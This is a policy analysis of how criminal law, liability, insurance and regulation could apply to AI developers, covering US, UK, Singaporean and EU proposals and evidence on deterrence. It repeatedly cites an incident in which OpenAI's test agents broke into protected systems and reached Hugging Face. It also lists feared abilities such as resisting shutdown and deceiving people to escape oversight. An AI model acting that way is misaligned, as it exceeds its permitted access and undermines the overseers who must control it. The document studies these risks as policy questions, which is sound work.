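Singapore's Penal Code Review Committee proposed general offences in 2018. Anyone who rashly, negligently or knowingly made, altered or used a computer program in a way that endangered people would face up to a year in prison or a fine of S$5,000, or both. Because this might not cover a program that learned something its user hadn't expected, the committee proposed the same penalty for a person in charge of a program likely to cause injury, danger or "annoyance to the public", if they knowingly failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

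The omission offence might have covered the break-in, since people at OpenAI saw warnings and let the testing go on. But it would also cover a lot of other software, because programs that annoy their users are common. The draft also left "likely" undefined, so it could mean a probability above 50% or just a risk that a sensible person would worry about. A fine of S$5,000 would be trivial for a large AI company, though a year in prison would matter to the engineer in charge.

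In 2021, a committee of the Singapore Academy of Law thought both offences needed a clearer account of what people had to do. It suggested workplace safety law as another model, under which the party best placed to control a system would have to take whatever measures were reasonably practicable. This is probably the best of the Singaporean ideas, because courts have decades of experience with the phrase "reasonably practicable" and regulators can publish guidance on what it means for each industry.

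### Building without permission

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. After the November elections, both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee (Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Under the bill, a prosecutor would have to prove only that someone had built or released a system without the right to do so, not that the system had caused harm or posed a particular danger.

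The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

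The limit on training is easy to apply. If 10,000 chips each carry out 400 trillion useful operations a second for 30 days, the total is

10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

A prosecutor could prove this from a data centre's records. But the number is weak evidence of whether the model is dangerous, and it is a tenth of the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

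The proposed ban on superintelligence covers something frightening but hard to measure. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3, covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Three weeks later, the sponsors described a system that exceeds human abilities across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The sponsors didn't specify which humans they meant in either description. A prosecutor could argue that some chatbots already qualify if the comparison is with an average adult, but the same chatbots might be legal if it is with the best specialist in every field. The ban would also cover a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody can safely test directly.

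The bill would also restrict "precursor" abilities, which Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* lists as greatly speeding up AI research, getting into protected systems without permission, resisting shutdown, helping with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, improving itself, and deceiving people to escape oversight. The bill would probably have covered OpenAI's agents, which got into protected systems without permission, and the sponsors cited that break-in as a reason for it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, although the sponsors might answer that those traits are why they want a pause.

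A developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. The bill partly allows for this by reserving prison for people who were reckless. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and outsiders who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. An executive who had good reason to expect a legal model, and stopped when tests showed otherwise, would probably not face prison. An executive who never ordered tests might also claim to have expected a legal model, so prosecutors would need the law to include a separate duty to test.

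Teknófilo adds that other staff could be banned from working in the AI industry for ten years, with a right to a review and possible exemptions for whistleblowers. This is better than imprisoning the engineer most directly involved, but ten years is most of a career in such a young field. The ban might hurt an on-call employee who let a test continue more than a fine would hurt the company. The company could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", losing its charter and forfeiting assets connected with the violation.

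The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison makes sense for a system that could kill millions of people, because prosecuting someone after the deaths would be too late. It makes much less sense for a company that trains a harmless translation program with more than 10²⁵ operations and no charter. In Britain, a manager whose gross negligence led to two workers drowning got 13 years. A fairer version would punish unlicensed training with fines and forfeiture, and keep long prison terms for people who knowingly continued to create a severe danger.

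The pause could also hinder safety work. According to Teknófilo, developers could modify advanced models during the pause only to remove precursor abilities or disable the models. Read strictly, this rule might stop a company from retraining a medical chatbot that had begun recommending lethal doses, because giving bad medical advice isn't a precursor ability.

Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill for a similar ban, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill would create offences punishable by large fines or prison, but that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Sobel's bill defines the banned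 systems as those able to damage national security by displacing or circumventing human authorities. This might be a little easier to prove than general superiority to humans, but prosecutors would still have to show what a system could do rather than what it did.

### Signing a safety statement

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, released an outline of the National AI Charter Act on October 1, 2026, but has not introduced it as a bill. AI companies would need a federal charter, as national banks do, and would have to renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that their executives would have to sign safety and compliance statements every quarter under penalty of perjury.

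Perjury is much easier to define than superintelligence. To convict an executive of perjury, a prosecutor would have to prove that an important statement was false and that the executive didn't believe it when signing. The prosecutor wouldn't need an expert to explain the model's behaviour or a victim to show what caused an injury.

Suppose an OpenAI executive had signed a statement in early July 2026 that all the company's tests were properly contained. Signing it could have been a crime if the executive had read the earlier warnings about agents reaching the internet, even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. However careless the company was, signing wouldn't have been a crime if nobody had passed those warnings on to the executive.

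American executives have signed similar statements about their companies' accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The first chief executive to stand trial under that law, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, said that subordinates had hidden a huge fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. An AI executive could use the same defence. Requiring specific statements would be the best way to weaken it. An executive who has to write "no agent reached the internet during our tests this quarter" will probably ask somebody to check. It is hard to prove that an executive lied by signing a statement of opinion such as "our safety procedures are adequate".

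Jayapal would also give companies a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. The outline doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't clear who would have this duty. A company could lose its charter for especially serious violations, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. Losing the charter would end its business without a criminal trial, and regulators could probably threaten this more often than prosecutors could bring perjury charges.

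### Self-driving cars in France and Britain

Driving laws have gone further than these proposals, partly because the driver is the obvious person to blame, and legislators had to decide whether to hold them liable. Under a French ordinance of 2021, a driver isn't criminally liable for offences that occur while an automated system is in control of the car and the driver is using it as intended. If the car kills or injures somebody during that time, the manufacturer can be guilty of causing unintentional harm, but the prosecutor still has to prove fault, and a developer's negligence is difficult to prove.

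Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a joint report by the Law Commissions, the public bodies that recommend legal reforms. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself. They must still be fit to drive and ready to take over if the car alerts them to. The Law Commissions distinguished this readiness from watching the road, since people can respond to a fire alarm without watching it all day.

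Someone who doesn't take over in time loses the immunity. The Law Commissions did not specify how many seconds the car must allow, and too short a period would put the blame back on a person who had no real chance to prevent the crash. Regulators could set the period by experiment, for example by interrupting a few hundred drivers in a simulator and measuring how long they take to understand the traffic around them.

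The French and British approaches also differ on who has to know the system's limits. French drivers keep their immunity only if they use the system under its stated conditions. The Law Commissions thought it unrealistic to expect people to check a long list of conditions before each journey, and wanted cars built so that they can't drive themselves in conditions they weren't designed for.

The British Act deals with companies mainly by making it an offence to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information. The offence is more serious if somebody dies or is badly hurt. As the Law Commissions designed it, the prosecutor would have to show that the information concerned a greater risk of a certain type of accident and that an accident of that type then happened, but not that truthful information would have prevented the harm. Managers who agreed to the deception,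 or knowingly let it happen, can be guilty too.

A similar offence for aircraft would have suited the Boeing case. Prosecutors charged Boeing only with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but under the British model the deaths would have been part of the offence.

The British rules would have changed less in the Uber case. Uber was still testing its car, and no regulator had authorised it to drive itself, so the safety driver would have had no immunity. Uber also might not have submitted an application for authorisation in which it could have misled anyone. OpenAI's break-in also happened during a test. An AI version of the British offence would therefore need to require companies to report on internal tests as well as products. It would also need a regulator that asked precise questions, because a company can't be guilty of withholding information it wasn't required to provide.

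### Developers abroad and open-weight models

A new US or British offence is of limited use against a developer in another country. Countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and many, including China, don't extradite their own citizens. Prosecutors can still target a foreign company's local staff, bank accounts and customers. Florida's suspension of business would hurt a company that sells subscriptions in Florida, but not a laboratory that does no business there.

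If only American companies have to stop, developers elsewhere can catch up, and the world may end up with equally dangerous models made by less careful people. This objection is stronger against a pause than against the other proposals. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Casar answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason for compulsory rules, but it doesn't address what happens if other countries don't adopt them. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls, either of which could take years to work.

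Anyone can download the learned numbers that make up an open-weight model, so once thousands of people have copies, no court order can withdraw it. Somebody can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer. Under Slabe's offence, publishing the model would probably count as deploying it, so the developer would have to show that it took reasonable precautions before release. These might include leaving dangerous material out of the training data and testing how easily other people could remove the safeguards. The developer can't monitor every copy, so it would be unreasonable to require it to.

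The person who removed the safeguards may be more to blame than the original developer. Florida's test of practical control would cover that person's company, if they had one and it offered the system in the state. Singapore's offences would cover anyone who endangered others by rashly altering a program. But someone who uploads a modified model anonymously may be impossible to find, and the original developer would then be the only party who could be prosecuted, whether or not it deserved to be.

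## Would criminal penalties prevent more harm than damages and insurance?

A new criminal offence is worth creating only if it prevents harm that lawsuits and insurance wouldn't. For ordinary accidents, civil law may be enough, because a company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. It works much less well for disasters that would cost more than the company owns. Criminal law can help with such disasters, but probably more by punishing companies that skip required precautions than by threatening them with prosecution after a catastrophe.

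### Paying, insuring and punishing

Damages compensate victims and give developers a financial reason to reduce risk. If a dosing program injures ten patients a year and each injury costs the developer $1 million in damages, a fix that prevents half the injuries is worth $5 million a year to the developer, even if nobody in government knows the fix exists.

Insurance spreads the cost of harm over many companies and years, so victims can get paid even if the developer has little money. Insurers also have a reason to monitor the companies they cover. For example, an insurer that would have to pay for a blackout will want to know whether the grid controller has a backup. But if insurers can't tell careful companies from careless ones and charge them all the same, insurance gives companies less reason to be careful.

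Criminal punishment condemns what someone did, and it can also restrain them by sending them to prison or banning them from an industry. Even a rich company can't have someone else serve its chief executive's prison sentence. But prosecutors bring few cases, and victims may get very little money from a conviction.

### Strict liability for frontier AI

American law makes people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Weil argues for treating frontier AI development in much the same way. Weil thinks negligence law has a gap. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the argument is that courts look for a reasonable precaution the developer left out, but some failures come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent.

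It isn't clear that courts would accept the comparison with dynamite. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, which supports the comparison because the rule covers only uncommon activities. Weil says the main question would be whether the work creates a highly significant risk even when developers take reasonable care.

Strict liability still can't make a company pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Weil's solution is to charge the company earlier, through punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. If courts could collect that sum only in the 1% of cases where the smaller accident happened, they would have to add

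$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

to the $10 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a court today could probably add less than $100 million.

The method also needs a smaller accident to happen first. Weil concedes that liability deters large disasters only if they are linked to smaller, more likely ones. Companies might learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely, so Weil wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. That makes sense in principle, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

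### The case for keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, would mostly keep negligence as the standard for liability, mainly because a general-purpose model brings benefits its developer isn't paid for. Suppose people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe. Most are trying to avoid an overdose, but a few want to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay whenever someone misuses the answer, and earns almost nothing when the answer saves a life, it will make the chatbot refuse too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

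Weil has suggested subsidising AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about this answer, because the developer would keep the money whether or not the chatbot refused.

Ramakrishnan also thinks the gap that worries Weil is smaller than it looks. A developer can be negligent simply by releasing a model despite a large remaining risk, which fits Choi's view that releasing a volatile system can itself be careless. In the lawsuits Ramakrishnan examined, every developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, and none had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

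Victims would still have to prove carelessness, which is expensive when the developer has most of the experts. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to purely financial or emotional harm, which negligence law rarely compensates. Someone defrauded by a badly tested AI sales agent might now have no negligence claim.

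This rule seems better for chatbots that give medical or legal advice. The argument from unpaid benefits is much weaker for the break-in at Hugging Face, because the world gained almost nothing from letting OpenAI's agents reach the internet. Requiring developers to pay when their models attack strangers, even without proof of fault, would discourage few useful services.

### When a company can't pay for the harm

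Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. For $300 million a year, the firm could halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an expected

0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million

of harm a year, so it is clearly worth buying. But the firm can't lose more than it has. Even if the law makes it liable for every dollar of harm, the precaution saves the firm only

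0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million

a year. A firm that cared only about money would run the risk.

Negligence gives the firm slightly more incentive to take the precaution than strict liability does. The precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, so a court should find the firm negligent for skipping it. A firm that buys it should owe nothing after a disaster, so it avoids the whole expected loss of 1% × $10 billion, or $100 million a year. That still isn't enough to justify spending $300 million, but if the precaution cost $80 million, the firm would buy it under negligence and not under strict liability.

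Ramakrishnan makes the same point about a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in a safer or a more profitable way. The safer release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable one has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

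After a first disaster, a company that expects damages to bankrupt it has little left to lose, and might rush into something even riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Insurance, prison or permission?

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil discusses requiring developers to buy liability insurance. If the firm had to insure against the full $100 billion, and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the precaution would cut its premium by $500 million a year, so the firm would pay for the precaution. With $50 billion of cover, the firm would break even on it, because the insurer's money and its own would put a total of $60 billion at stake.

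| Rule | What the precaution saves the firm each year | Would the firm pay $300 million for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $50 million | No |
| Negligence, if courts never make mistakes | $100 million | No |
| Strict liability with $50 billion of insurance | $300 million | It breaks even |
| Strict liability with full insurance | $500 million | Yes |

It might be impossible to buy that much cover. American nuclear operators have to insure each site for about $500 million, and if an accident costs more, every reactor's owner has to contribute to a shared fund. This provides roughly $16 billion in total, and the nuclear industry has decades of records. The firm's cover would also be hard to price, because by the 3/n rule it would need about 300 years without a disaster to show that the yearly chance was below 1%.

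*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a jointly owned company, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Rivals understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does, and they would lose money if another member was careless. But five firms worth $10 billion each could pay only half of a $100 billion loss, even if they gave up everything they owned. Their models might also share a flaw. A mutual insurer therefore seems more useful for monitoring its members than for paying after the worst disasters.

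Threatening executives with prison avoids the limit on what a company can pay. Suppose prosecutors would convict the responsible executive after one disaster in four. An executive who skips the precaution then has a 1 in 400 chance each year of going to prison:

1% × 25% = 0.25%.

That might frighten some people, but a bonus for saving $300 million is paid every year. Now suppose the law makes it a crime to run the system without the precaution, whether or not anyone dies. If inspectors catch half the offenders and prosecutors convict half of those, the chance of conviction rises to 25%, a hundred times higher. Even a sentence of a few months could then outweigh the bonus.

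In 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine. In 2015, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the company's former head, of conspiring to break mine safety rules, without having to decide whether that had caused the deaths. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison, the maximum for a misdemeanour, which seems short given the number of deaths.

Ramakrishnan suggests using civil law against individuals too. Directors might have to pay damages personally after a catastrophe if their company had never hired independent evaluators or had left out a precaution that a similar developer used. This would affect people who care little about the company's survival once they have sold their shares, though no director could pay more than a tiny fraction of $100 billion.

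Prior approval closes the gap most directly, because a regulator can refuse to let the firm operate without the precaution. The firm will then buy it if the business earns more than $300 million a year. But the regulator has to know that the precaution exists and roughly how well it works, whereas liability can give the firm a reason to act on knowledge that only it has.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, concluded that liability should support regulation rather than replace it, partly because damages can't deter harms larger than a company's resources. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagreed, and wanted liability to be the main tool. For harms a company can pay for, Weil has a good case. For the $100 billion disaster, the numbers favour van der Merwe and colleagues unless somebody is willing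 to sell a great deal of insurance.

### The civil law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. People who suffer injury, or damage to their private property or data, will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes that proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that an update introduced or for what a product learned after its sale.

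The families in the blackout example could therefore sue the controller's developer without finding out who forgot about ice. But companies can't claim under the directive, and member states may let manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also wouldn't have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, since the victim was a company and OpenAI's test wasn't a product on the market.

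A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed that a company's fault led to the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

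In the United States, ordinary negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan. Courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, although a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that Character Technologies' chatbots were products. California has ruled out the defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

The SAFE AI Act's liability clause covers models' unintended actions against outsiders. It fits the Hugging Face break-in better than product liability does because it doesn't require a sale. Its strength will depend on whether victims have to prove carelessness. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties, but the sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's wording.

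Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would allow both negligence and strict liability claims, and would treat a deployer who substantially modifies a system as its developer (Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers, stop them from passing the cost on to others by contract, and leave negligence claims in place.

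An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do nearly the opposite. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would limit developers' liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, developers would have to publish safety reports and show that they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. If this removed liability altogether, a merely negligent firm would not reduce the damages it owed by buying the $300 million precaution. It is hard to see why negligent firms should escape liability for the largest disasters in particular.

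### Does fear of prosecution make people hide failures?

The usual objection to criminal penalties is that people will stop admitting mistakes. Lawsuits already give companies a reason not to test for dangers, and the threat of prison could strengthen it.

Evidence from aviation suggests that people report fewer mistakes when they fear punishment. In 2001 Denmark promised not to punish air traffic controllers for most mistakes they reported, and kept the reports confidential. According to Peter Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. In the Netherlands, a prosecutor took controllers to court over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport, and a controllers' representative said reports fell by about half afterwards.

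These figures suggest that fear matters, but neither comes from a controlled study. Denmark also made it an offence not to report an incident, so the increase came from both protection and threat. Confidentiality probably also helped, because journalists could previously obtain reports.

Aviation still allows punishment. Under "just culture", the principle behind these rules, people aren't punished for honest mistakes but remain responsible for gross negligence and deliberate violations. A 2014 EU regulation protects people who report incidents, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Criminal penalties for negligence can coexist with a reporting system as long as people trust prosecutors not to pursue smaller mistakes.

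The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada and found similar attitudes to telling patients about errors, even though American doctors face a much harsher legal environment. But doctors may describe themselves as more honest than they are. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied a programme at the University of Michigan's hospitals that admitted errors and offered compensation. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. The programme may not have caused the fall, because the study had no control group and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too, but admitting errors at least didn't lead to many more lawsuits.

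Both studies are about civil claims, and a criminal case from Tennessee is more worrying. In 2017 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, took the wrong drug from a computerised cabinet and gave it to a patient, who died. Vaught admitted the mistake at once. The hospital didn't report it to the regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip the next year. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide, and the sentence was three years' probation. The hospital faced no criminal charge. Other nurses could reasonably become afraid to admit mistakes, and hospitals could reasonably conclude that they risk little by not reporting them.

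The L'Aquila trial was about false reassurance before an earthquake, though people often cite it as a case of scientists going to prison for failing to predict one. In March 2009, after months of small tremors, experts met in the Italian city to assess the risk. An official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, wrongly told a television reporter that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors argued that false reassurance had persuaded some of the victims to stay indoors. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended.

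None of those convicted in the L'Aquila trial served the six-year sentence, but the trial may have changed how officials behaved. In January 2013, Tuscan authorities told thousands of people to spend a night outdoors after a tremor, and no larger earthquake followed. Critics blamed the L'Aquila verdict for the warning. Prosecution may therefore lead officials to issue too many warnings. An AI company that feared a manslaughter charge might report far too many of its users to the police.

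How much of this applies to AI depends on who is reporting. An air traffic controller who reports a near miss is often the only witness, so safety depends on the controller speaking up. An AI company usually has logs, and the people who notice a failure may not be those who caused it. It would make sense to protect an engineer who reports that agents have reached the internet, but not an executive who reads the report and does nothing. Prosecutors could also offer leniency to a company that comes forward early. American antitrust law gives immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, even though its executives could otherwise go to prison. Incident reporting laws would also make it riskier to hide a failure.

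### Do criminal penalties deter companies?

The best studies mostly measure the effects of inspections, civil fines and publicity, and very few isolate the effect of a criminal conviction. A systematic review by Simpson and colleagues (2014) found little consistent evidence that punishment alone deters corporate crime. Combining several methods, such as inspections and penalties, had more reliable effects.

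Inspections can reduce injuries even if the threatened penalties are small. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones they hadn't chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of injuries was 26% lower. This is unusually good evidence because the choice was random.

Penalties seem to prevent some additional harm, though not always. Gray and Mendeloff (2005) followed American factories after inspections that led to a penalty. Injuries fell by 19% in the early 1980s, by 11% around 1990, and by only about 1% in the mid-1990s. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution cut violations by paper mills across the same state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that hadn't been fined also responded, because they had learned that the regulator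 was serious about enforcement.

Publicity can be even more effective. The US workplace safety agency used to issue press releases about penalties above a certain amount. Johnson (2020) compared otherwise similar cases just above and just below that cut-off. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73% fewer violations, roughly the effect of 210 inspections. Ramakrishnan also cites research suggesting that companies fear damage to their reputation more than losing money in court. This gives some support for prosecution, since criminal trials attract attention, but regulators can publish their findings without a trial.

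These results apply only partly to AI. Factories have injuries every year, so managers can see whether their precautions work and researchers can count the injuries. Nobody can measure whether a law has reduced a 1% chance of catastrophe to 0.5%. The handful of frontier developers is also too small to convincingly compare those that inspectors visited with those they didn't.

Inspectors could still count failures that happen often enough to measure, such as skipped tests, monitors that weren't running and late incident reports. The workplace studies suggest that frequent checks, modest fines and publicity would reduce these failures. Prison seems most useful for people who keep breaking the rules after an inspector has caught them, or who falsify the records that inspectors rely on.
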